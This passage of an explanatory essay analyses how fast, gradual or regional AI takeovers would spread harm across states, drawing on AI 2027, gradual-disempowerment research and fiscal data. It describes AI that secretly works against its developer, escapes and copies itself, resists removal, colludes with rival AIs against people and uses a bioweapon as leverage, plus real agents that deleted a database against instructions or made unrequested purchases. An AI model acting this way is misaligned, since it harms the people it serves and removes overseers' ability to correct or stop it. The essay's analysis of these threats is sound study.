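# How the speed of an AI takeover shapes the distribution of harm across states

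## What do "fast" and "gradual" mean when people lose control of AI?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry. Experts still disagree widely about how likely it is, and they also disagree about how it would happen. Some expect a sudden, worldwide event in which a very capable system escapes its developers and overpowers everyone within days or months. Others expect people to give up control in small steps over many years, with some countries further along than others. The difference matters to a government because it affects whether the country would suffer before its rivals, along with them, or hardly at all.

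Official definitions of loss of control differ on how hard the loss must be to reverse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes losses that people later reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) limits it to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The broader European definition is better for comparing states, because one country may recover from a loss that another cannot.

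Many scenarios begin with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may set a target that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. People can also lose control of AI that is not misaligned, if they rely on it so heavily that they stop supervising it.

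An AI takeover is a loss of control that ends with AI systems, not people, holding decisive power over the world or a part of it. A bank that cannot stop a runaway trading program for an afternoon has lost control of the program, but that is not a takeover. Losing control also does not require superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose some control to systems far below that level. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they treat it as relative, so one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. They write about individuals, organised groups and humanity rather than governments, but a government is an organised group with goals, and their account does not require all governments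 to lose control together.

### Takeoff speed and takeover speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeover speed is how long passes between the first serious loss of control and the point at which people can no longer regain it. Takeoff speed depends on technical progress, while takeover speed also depends on what people have connected AI to, how soon they notice trouble and what they can still switch off.

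In a short 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave an early account of why takeoff speed matters for strategy. They called a takeoff fast if it lasted months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasted years or decades. Other writers had mostly discussed which was more likely, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which would be better and favoured slow. In a slow takeoff, they argued, safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with and could fit their work to it. Public concern would spread, perhaps bringing hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Competitors would have time to catch up, and commercial developers would probably license out copies, so many parties would hold advanced AI.

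Only that last point concerns states. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought such a world would, in the short term, stay "closer to the existing balance of power", though they were unsure whether a wide spread of AI power was good overall. They concluded that people with any influence should push towards a slow takeoff, and that technical safety researchers should concentrate on the fast case, where little other work would get done and each extra piece would matter more.

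Even a slow takeoff could upset the balance of power. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could pull far enough ahead to dominate the world, even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, offered an improved version and revised his overall view. His case is better read as a warning about a possibility than as a forecast.

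The 2014 definition also combined two endpoints that could be far apart in time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord let a takeoff end either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates look late after the progress of the past three years. Differences in wording alone could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, but that is too little to explain a gap of 69 years. The respondents evidently expected a long delay between AI being able to do work and people having it do that work.

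Fast progress can therefore precede a slow takeover. Suppose a laboratory's system passes the best human experts within a year, but ministries, banks and armies take another fifteen years to hand their decisions over to it and its successors. The takeoff lasted one year, but the takeover could take the next fifteen. The blogger Scott Alexander's personal estimates in *My AI Opinions* (2026) roughly fit this pattern. He gives even odds that AI will clearly surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives the same odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that starting point.

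Slow progress can also precede a sudden takeover. Suppose AI improves a little every month for twenty years, and safeguards improve more slowly, until one month a system can get past all of them. The takeover might then last a week. A forum post from early 2026, *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, compares this to chess. Engines gained about 50 points a year for forty years on the Elo scale of playing strength. Yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. The reversal was this quick because, under the Elo formula, a player with a rating lead of *d* points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which barely changes when the lead is very large or very negative and rises steeply around zero.

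The analogy is limited because ten years is fast only compared with forty, and because an AI would need several abilities at once to take over, such as persuasion, AI research and copying itself out of a laboratory. The post concedes that these might arrive at different times or in different systems, which would give people a chance to study them separately.

A fast takeover is one completed within days to months, before states can respond separately. A gradual loss of control builds over years through many partial steps. A regional loss of control is one whose serious effects stay, at least for a time, within one country or region, and it can be fast or gradual.

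The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh made a similar distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), between "decisive" risks, which arrive as abrupt large-scale events, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Published scenarios vary in the same way. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable smuggles out copies of itself and creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources. *AI 2027* describes a more gradual process, in which each model helps build the next until a badly misaligned one makes sure that its successor is worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, rates *AI 2027* as much more realistic than the Sable scenario because it depends less on a sudden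 jump in ability. The essay also predicts that people would see some warning signs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. This assumption matters when comparing countries because a war or a chip shortage could halt progress in one country but not another. The two patterns can also occur in sequence. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, described how people might lose control of a frontier model by borrowing Hemingway's line about going bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly."

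### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

How quickly people lose control is a poor guide to how bad the result is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to grade the outcomes. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and judged only 12 concrete enough for an economic estimate. They then rated the 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. Two boundaries on these scales divide the outcomes into three degrees.

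Deviation, the mildest category, causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it easily. In the real examples Stix and colleagues give, a coding system wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. They set the upper boundary of deviation at a loss of about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government threshold for a national-level event. They do not count deviation as loss of control, although they admit that a literal reading of the European definition would include it.

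Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal.

Strict loss of control lies beyond the second boundary, existential catastrophe, where the damage is maximal and permanent. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction. Stix and colleagues stress that strict loss of control affects all nations even if events in only one or a few set it off, and they infer that every state has an interest in how the others manage their AI.

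The scheme provides useful vocabulary, but its method leaves gaps. The authors used the same economic estimate for both scales, so their plot could not show a harm that is severe but brief, or modest but permanent. They also left out human disempowerment, the best-known form of gradual loss, because they considered it too uncertain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers that case, in which people might remain numerous and prosperous yet permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. To qualify, they must also have lost every realistic means of regaining that influence, so dependence on AI or a temporary interruption of control would not be enough.

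A loss of control is also hard to date. Stix and colleagues call it a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when they lost control, especially in advance. The end of a takeover may be just as hard to date. *My AI Opinions* places the "point of no return" where people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, which could be years before it harmed anyone. Alexander puts the chance of reaching that point within three years of human-level AI at 25%, within ten years at 50% and within fifty at 75%. These are not estimates of takeover speed, because he counts from human-level AI rather than from the first loss of control, but the wide range suggests that people know little about that speed.

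### Four ways harm can differ between states

Stix and colleagues measure severity by adding up the damage to everyone, so a disaster that ruined one small country could score the same as one that harmed every country a little. Their degrees do not sort harm by state. The four distinctions below are inferences from the literature rather than findings in it.

Harm can reach countries at different times. A country that hands its tax office and power grid to AI in 2028 faces risks that a slower neighbour does not face until 2035. The neighbour may also get a warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable AI incident that alerts people to a larger danger. *My AI Opinions* gives even odds of a warning shot before the point of no return, though Alexander counts only incidents that frighten people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did.

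Harm that strikes on the same day can also differ in severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI's setting that affect how bad a loss of control would be, namely how critical the systems it works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Countries differ on all three. One may let AI agents run hospitals and payments unsupervised, while another requires human supervision.

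Some states may be able to undo the harm when others cannot. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and notes that the impossible ones will not always end in extinction or catastrophe. Whether the harm can be reversed is therefore a separate question from how severe it is. Reversing it also depends on what happens abroad. Gruetzemacher writes that an incident may occur in a single state while the AI system entrenches itself globally. A government could then clear the system from its own data centres and still face it across the border.

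Finally, harm can change a state's position relative to its rivals. If two rival economies of equal size each lose 30%, they remain equal. If one loses 10% and the other 30%, the first is poorer than before but almost 30% larger than its rival. A government might count that as a gain if it cares mainly about its rank, but not if it cares about its citizens' welfare. Relative position stops mattering only if no state keeps any meaningful power.

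The table lists what we expect in each case, reasoning from these distinctions. The fast column assumes the takeover reaches the whole world.

| | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Regional loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| When harm arrives | Almost everywhere within days to months | Years apart, depending on how each state uses AI | First in one country or region; elsewhere later or never |
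| How severe it is | Extreme in most or all states | Uneven, from mild dependence to loss of self-government | Severe inside the region, mostly indirect outside it |
| Whether people can reverse it | Probably not, in any state | Often at first, less as dependence deepens | Perhaps, if the AI system has no foothold elsewhere |
| Position relative to rivals | Soon irrelevant, as no state keeps decisive power | Can shift several times as states lose control at different rates | Rivals outside the region may gain, at least for a time |

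## Would a fast takeover harm every state equally?

Researchers who expect a fast takeover usually describe it as a loss for humanity as a whole. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and think it would probably end in human extinction. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US think tank IAPS, applies the idea to rival states. If the United States built a superintelligence and failed to control it, the AI could disempower the United States and China alike, so it would hardly matter which country had built it. But this conclusion depends on several premises about technology and about how an AI would treat people in different countries.

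### The steps and their premises

A fast takeover would start with rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better systems, which do the research faster still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could become an "intelligence explosion" that carries AI from human level to superintelligence very quickly. For this to happen, each round of improvement has to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

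*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) measures the effect with a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. A multiplier of 50 gives about a year of ordinary progress every week. The multiplier does not change the hard limits on what can be discovered. If human researchers would have reached those limits after five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 reaches them in 18 to 37 days, and progress stops there. Experiments also need computing power, which limits the speedup. At one point in the scenario, AI does the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster.

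Next, the AI must gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no government or coalition could stop it. Self-improvement helps because it turns a short lead in time into a long lead in ability. If it multiplies the pace of research by 50, a rival two months behind lacks discoveries that would ordinarily take more than eight years. The lead must also survive theft and sabotage, and the AI must be able to turn it into power. IAPS suggests that a leader could disrupt rivals' AI work, build up an economic and industrial advantage, and then develop new weapons. Barnett and Scher are more cautious, and list turning a lead into power as a separate, difficult challenge for any US national project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats a decisive military advantage as one of the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race.

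For the harm to be equal, the AI itself must also hold the advantage, rather than a state that controls it. If the US government kept control of a superintelligence, the United States would gain while other countries lost most of their influence. IAPS points out that an AI takeover would be no better for China than American dominance, but it would be much worse for the United States.

Finally, the AI must remove people's ability to resist. To do this without cutting off its own supply of electricity and spare parts, it needs power stations, chip factories and robots that run without human workers. It also has to reach people everywhere. Even then, harm would be equal only if the AI had no reason to favour one country's people over another's.

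The argument has seven premises: research keeps accelerating, the lead lasts, ability turns into power, the AI rather than a state holds that power, it can do without people, it can reach everyone, and it favours no one. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give all seven together about a 21% chance. The real figure should be higher, because an AI that could outwit every government could probably also design the robots it would need to do without people.

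### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* works through these steps month by month. Its story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, which the authors thought more likely, almost everyone dies. OpenBrain is a fictional US company that leads the field, DeepCent is its Chinese rival, and Agent-2 to Agent-5 are successive OpenBrain models. The table sorts the events by what each group of states has lost.

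| Date in the scenario | United States | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Sole possession of Agent-2, which Chinese spies steal | Nothing yet; it gains a strong model | Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails |
| May to August 2027 | Nothing that officials can see | Its last spy at OpenBrain and much of its hope of catching up, with 10% of the world's AI computing power against 70% for US companies | A view of the leading models; even close US allies get only limited access to Agent-3 |
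| September to October 2027 | Effective oversight of Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and secretly works against the company | Time, as its models stay two months behind | Influence over events; European leaders, India, Israel and Russia join China in demanding a pause, and OpenBrain continues |
| November to December 2027 | Probably the last plausible chance to regain control | Its chance of a pause treaty, when Washington refuses major concessions | Probably the same last chance, without having had a part in the decision |
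| 2028 to 2029 | Real authority over its economy and armed forces | The same, as its own misaligned AI makes a secret deal with Agent-5 | Control of growing areas of land that robot factories occupy |
| Mid-2030 | Almost its whole population | Almost its whole population | Almost their whole populations |

The takeover takes about three months, from the loss of oversight in September 2027 to the end of the year. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, co-author Eli Lifland also put the point of no return in late 2027. The deaths come two and a half years later because the AI loses little by waiting and uses the time to build an industrial base that can run without people.

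Before 2028, the losses in the table are very unequal. Most governments never have an advanced AI of their own to lose control of, but they lose their say over the future because two other countries make all the important decisions. *AI 2027* shows this more clearly in its other ending, where OpenBrain slows down and keeps its AI under human control. Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures", European AI remains too weak to matter, and the Middle East, Africa and South America lose influence. Humanity survives in that ending, but the gap between states remains. States end up equal in the race ending because the leading AIs are misaligned.

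AI 2027's authors have changed their minds about several parts of the scenario, though they had always allowed that progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then moved back towards the original dates, and in November they expected AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In the scenario, it takes less than a year to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Lifland's median in the podcast was two years, with about a one-in-five chance of more than ten.

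The AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), replaces the single dominant company with three American rivals only a month apart. If several AIs compete, none of them might be able to dictate what happens to every country.

The change that matters most for equal harm is to the scenario's ending. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and recalls that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. A superintelligence would give up little by keeping people alive. For example, it could move them all to Antarctica and accept a slightly slower industrial build-up. If some people survive, the harm could differ between states, depending on which countries the survivors come from.

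### A model that includes the middle powers

*AI 2027* gives most countries only a few lines. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), published at ai-scenarios.com, covers middle powers, the states that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI, in more detail. It assumes that no international arrangement prevents dangerous AI development and that access to AI largely determines power. A race between the superpowers then ends in one of three ways. One superpower may come to dominate the world. A superpower that believes it is falling behind may attack before it is too late, starting a highly destructive war. Or people may lose control of a powerful AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

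Middle powers have few good options in this model. They can ally themselves with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, avoids a great-power war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects its ally's sovereignty, which the ally could not force it to do. Even a close ally might know little while it waited. In *AI 2027*, London does not learn how capable OpenBrain's unreleased models are.

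The first outcome would divide states sharply into the dominant power and everyone else, and the second into those that fought the war and those that stayed out. Only loss of control makes the patron and its ally lose together. Even then, the patron would bear far more of the blame, because it accepts the risk in exchange for a chance at dominance and can still decide to slow down. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a later paper by the same team, argues that middle powers have little or no control over whether the superpowers avert extinction.

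### Where the harm could still differ

Neither scenario ranks countries by how they would fare in a takeover, so the comparisons here are inferences from their details.

States could lose control of their AI at different times, but a delay helps a state only if its government can still do something useful with the extra time. In *AI 2027*, the US government loses effective control of its AI a few months before China does. China gets some benefit from the delay, because its safety researchers convince the General Secretary that misalignment is a real danger. But China cannot save itself without American agreement, and the US government refuses to negotiate.

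Casualties could also differ between states. The weapon in *AI 2027* spreads silently from major cities until almost everyone carries it, so living in the countryside offers very little protection. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this kind of extinction is far from certain if both sides gain AI powers instead of just one. If he is right, a country with good disease detection and its own vaccine factories might lose far fewer people than one with neither. Land might also matter, because an AI that covered plains and ice caps with solar panels, as the one in the scenario does, would displace some populations long before others.

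An AI might also bargain with states. Lifland describes another scenario, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, in which an AI releases a bioweapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. Rendall and colleagues quote researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world. Either offer would divide states into those that help the AI and those it harms.

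An AI has most reason to bargain with other countries when it is weak. Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would usually do better to stay inside a leading company, where it would have far more chips than it could find outside, and gain influence over the government from there. It would need foreign helpers mainly if it had to escape early or could not yet run its own factories. Once it could run them, the helpers would have nothing left to offer and no way to enforce the deal. Collaboration might protect a country for a few years, or permanently if the AI happened to keep its promises.

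Remote populations are the last exception. In *AI 2027*, drones hunt down the few survivors in bunkers and submarines, but an AI less able or less inclined to reach remote people might leave them alone. A few hundred people live on Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic. If they alone survived, humanity would have avoided extinction, but Britain would no longer exist as a state in any useful sense.

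How much the death toll matters to a government that has lost all power depends on why it wanted power. Its rank among states is gone however many of its citizens survive, but if it cared about their lives, losing half the population is much better than losing everyone.

The differences affect a government's decisions only if it can predict them. Lifland recalls giving the specific AI goals in *AI 2027* a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, even though they were the authors' best guess. A government that doesn't know what goals the AI will have can hardly predict whether it will favour their people. If two states each have a 30% chance of being the one whose people an AI spares, they face the same risk beforehand, even though one may end up far better off. Remoteness and good defences against disease are easier to predict, and would justify a slightly lower estimate of the risk for some countries.

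The good years before the deaths are easier to foresee. *AI 2027* describes rapid growth and new medicines in 2028 and 2029, with the boom starting in the United States. A government that looked no further than the next election might value those years and keep racing partly because of them.

### Could any AI gain a decisive advantage?

Several scholars doubt that a lead in AI would quickly become a decisive military advantage, the assumption on which equal harm most depends. In the debate about nuclear weapons that Rendall and colleagues review, some analysts fear that superintelligence could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.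 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give this some support, since they think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. New inventions also have to be procured and produced before they change a war.

Even *AI 2027* contains evidence for the sceptics. In its slowdown ending, two AIs of similar ability leave the United States and China in a cyberwarfare deadlock. When the American AI pulls ahead, with a progress multiplier of 200 to China's 150, US cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%. That would seriously handicap China, but it would still have its government and missiles.

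Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas asking how people could defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule out the danger, but it gives little idea of how likely it is. Lifland replies more specifically that small leads may grow by themselves. A company with better AI gets more value from each chip, so it can afford to buy chips from its competitors.

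The most persuasive reply is that an AI may not need to defeat anyone's missiles. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the enemy values, but a country has no foreign city to threaten if the AI runs in its own data centres and advises its own generals. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains power because officials find its advice excellent, and the armed forces adopt it because they fear China. The American and Chinese AIs then agree to support each other against people, so their rivalry doesn't protect anyone. Lifland thinks several misaligned AIs could probably cooperate this way, but is unsure because it depends on how similar their goals are.

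This reply makes a takeover more plausible but equal and simultaneous harm less plausible. An AI that gains power by being useful will gain it first in the countries that use it most. A nuclear-armed state that kept AI out of its military command would still have its weapons after Washington and Beijing had lost control of theirs. *AI 2027* deals with such states only briefly, in a ​scenario where countries around the world accept robot factories because the profits are high. Unless the AI had a weapon that no country could defend against, a takeover would be equally bad everywhere only if nearly every important government handed over power within the same short period.

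## How would harm fall across states if control were lost gradually?

If governments hand over power at different times, they will also lose control at different times, and some may not notice when it happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. In it, people lose influence because economies, cultures and governments slowly stop needing them, and no AI has to escape, plot or attack anyone.

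### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that large institutions serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, choose what to buy or go to court. They also steer institutions implicitly, because an economy needs workers and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants revenue has a reason to build schools and keep its people healthy, whatever its ministers believe. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it.

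AI could weaken both kinds of influence. People who could no longer sell their labour would have less money to spend, so firms would have less reason to make what those people want. Some demand might come from AI systems instead of people. Kulveit points out in the February 2026 essay *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that if AI systems owned capital and spent it on their own goals, economists should probably count that spending as consumption.

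In the past, beliefs that stopped people from working or raising children tended to die out with the people who held them. That limit would weaken if AI did the work and produced most of the culture. Kulveit compares an adult in such a world to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new.

A state that taxes machines and uses them to police its streets depends much less on its citizens' work and consent. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or minerals rather than taxes on its people's labour. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also argues that labour-replacing AI gives the powerful less reason to care about everyone else.

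### How the pressure spreads

A change in one of these areas can speed up change in the others. A company that replaces its staff with AI may earn higher profits and spend some of them lobbying for looser rules that let it replace more staff. The dismissed workers then need more support from the state at a time when it depends on them less. People who take advice from an AI every day may also see little wrong with letting it draft laws.

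One area could also correct another, for example if voters made their government tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this only shifts the burden, because most people would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their work.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that harms such as unemployment, disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks could together do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that change is slow enough for people to follow. He concludes only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study.

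A state that keeps people in control can fall behind rivals that hand control to AI. Suppose one country keeps people in charge of its ministries, companies and armed forces while its rival lets AI take over. If the AI is cheaper and faster, the rival's economy grows more quickly, it can afford more weapons, and it reacts sooner in a crisis. The cautious country's citizens keep control of a state that has less and less influence. Its leaders can foresee this, so they may automate even if they would prefer that nobody did. The disadvantage is smaller if the AI is unreliable, because the cautious country then avoids the AI's mistakes.

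### Four kinds of state

We know of no study that compares how different kinds of state would lose control gradually, so this comparison is our own reasoning, supported in parts by recent data. We assume that AI can do most office work at the start, that robots improve more slowly, and that no war or AI attack interrupts the next ten years. We are more confident in the order of events than in the dates.

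| | Tax revenue | Bargaining power with AI suppliers | Ability to reverse course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developer, such as the United States | Strong for several years, then increasingly dependent on a few very profitable companies | Strong at first, because the suppliers are under its laws; weaker once its armed forces and budget rely on them | Technically the best of the four, but politically expensive after about five years |
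| Rich importer of AI, such as the United Kingdom | Under pressure within a few years, as payments for AI go abroad | Fair while it is a valuable market; poor once public services run on foreign models | Good while experienced staff remain; by year ten it may need its suppliers' help |
| Exporter of labour-intensive goods and services, such as Bangladesh or the Philippines | Falls early where exports are office services, later where they are factory goods | Weak throughout | It can keep people in charge at home, but cannot bring back foreign customers |
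| State funded by resource rents, such as Saudi Arabia | Stable, or rising if AI increases demand for its energy | Good while suppliers want its energy and money | Affordable throughout, but its rulers have less reason to try each year |

The United States, the leading developer, has a lot of labour income to lose. According to *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), individual income and payroll taxes raised $4.4 trillion of the $5.2 trillion in federal revenue in 2025, or 84%. CBO expects the share to be 83% in 2036, so its forecast includes no large shift away from taxing work. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, but payroll taxes fall on work, and they raised about $1.75 trillion. If payroll tax receipts fell by a fifth, the government would lose $350 billion a year, and corporate tax receipts would have to rise by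 more than three quarters to replace it.

This erosion has not started. CBO (2026) found that the tax withheld from workers' paychecks rose by 4% in the first eight months of the 2026 fiscal year because wages and salaries grew. Corporate tax receipts fell by 24% over nine months, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The most likely cause is the larger deductions for investment that Congress passed in 2025, not AI itself. But AI companies invest heavily, so the fall suggests that a government can't count on taxes on profits to replace taxes on wages.

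We expect American citizens to lose influence over their government well before the government loses influence over the world. The government could still order data centres on US soil to shut down, but by then many voters, investors and suppliers might depend on those data centres for their income. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a scenario in which these people form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend the system with money and political power.

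A rich country that imports its AI would first lose money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like the United Kingdom that buys its AI from a foreign company. The company charges more than the service costs to run and collects the difference as a licence fee. Local firms deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so almost no corporate tax is paid on it. The AI company's owner then uses the money to buy local companies. In the simulation, about 13% of national output leaves the country in every period, and foreign owners end up with about 70% of the country's capital.

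The British government can slow foreigners' acquisition of British capital by taxing AI revenue or licence fees. A 15% tax on income from robots still leaves foreigners with 64% of the capital, because most of the profit comes from the AI model and not from the machines. A 10% levy on AI revenue reduces their share to about half, and a 30% tax on the licence fee, with the proceeds paid to citizens, reduces it to about 40%. If the foreign owners take their money home as goods instead of buying companies, they acquire no British capital, but British output settles about a quarter lower.

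The size of these effects is uncertain. Wossnig assumed the profit margin instead of estimating it, and the figures describe the economy after hundreds of simulated periods, so only the early effects would appear within ten years. He considers 13% cautious because the fee could grow to a quarter of output or more as AI became essential. The political problem could come sooner. Britain already has a 2% levy on digital services, and levies of this kind have angered the United States. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on American models would find it harder to raise the rate.

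Losing staff could make the dependence hard to undo. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that by the time lost jobs show up in tax receipts, the damage to institutions may already be deep. A ministry that dismissed its experienced officials could not simply rehire them five years later. Some would have retired, and few younger people would have learned the work.

A country that exports labour can be harmed even if it adopts no AI itself. If American companies replace their call centres with AI, workers in Manila lose their jobs, whatever the Philippine government decides. Clothing workers would probably keep their jobs longer, because automating sewing requires robots that are both cheap and dexterous.

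Kulveit argues that trade would not protect people's incomes if an AI could copy itself. In standard trade theory, even a country that is worse at everything can export whatever it is least bad at, because its more productive partners have better uses for their time. But an AI's time would be worth only the cost of running another copy, so a person's labour might sell for a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. The theory would still hold, but nobody could live on that wage. Labour exporters could therefore be the first to lose much of their income. Their people could also be the last to lose control of their own institutions, because these countries can't afford to automate them.

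Revenue is the smallest worry for a resource-rich state, because its income never depended much on its citizens' work. For the same reason, their influence over the government may already be weak. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI usage, predicts that governments that live on AI revenue will lose their incentive to look after citizens, as oil states may have done. Rulers of an oil state still need people to serve as police, soldiers and officials, but AI could remove that need as well. The argument is weaker for Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and still has them. A government's source of revenue affects how it treats people but does not fully determine it.

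### Why early losses can look like gains

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. Most measures of national success would miss relative disempowerment.

Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year, of which workers receive 55. Over ten years, the first automates heavily. Its output grows to 150, but its workers' share falls to 30%, so they receive 45. The second automates slowly. Its output grows to 120 and its workers' share stays at 55%, so they receive 66. The first country's economy is now 25% larger than the second's, and it can pay for a bigger army. But its workers earn almost a third less than the second country's workers, and 18% less than they did before. A government that judges itself mainly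 by its rank among states would call this a success, and the slower country might copy it.

The United States shows part of this pattern. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) observed that productivity and output were growing while the benefits went increasingly to business owners and investors. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, official figures put labour's share of output at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, while corporate profits rose by 9%. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the official labour share index fell again in the third quarter, to 1.6% below its level a year earlier.

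AI may have little to do with the fall in labour's share so far. The share was already falling long before today's AI existed, from 63.9% in early 2000. Using data up to the first quarter of 2026 and a measure that leaves out taxes on production and imports, Haver Analytics wrote that the expected fall due to AI "hasn't happened yet". A lower labour share also doesn't prove that people have lost control. Pensioners earn no wages, but they have plenty of influence over governments because they vote. A better warning sign would be a government that could no longer change what AI did in its ministries or markets, even when voters clearly wanted it to.

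The government of a country that imports AI could report falling inequality while foreigners were buying most of the country's companies. In Wossnig's simulation, measured inequality in Britain falls when a foreign company collects the profits, because the people who become rich live in San Francisco or Shenzhen and do not appear in British statistics.

### Could people keep control through ownership and law?

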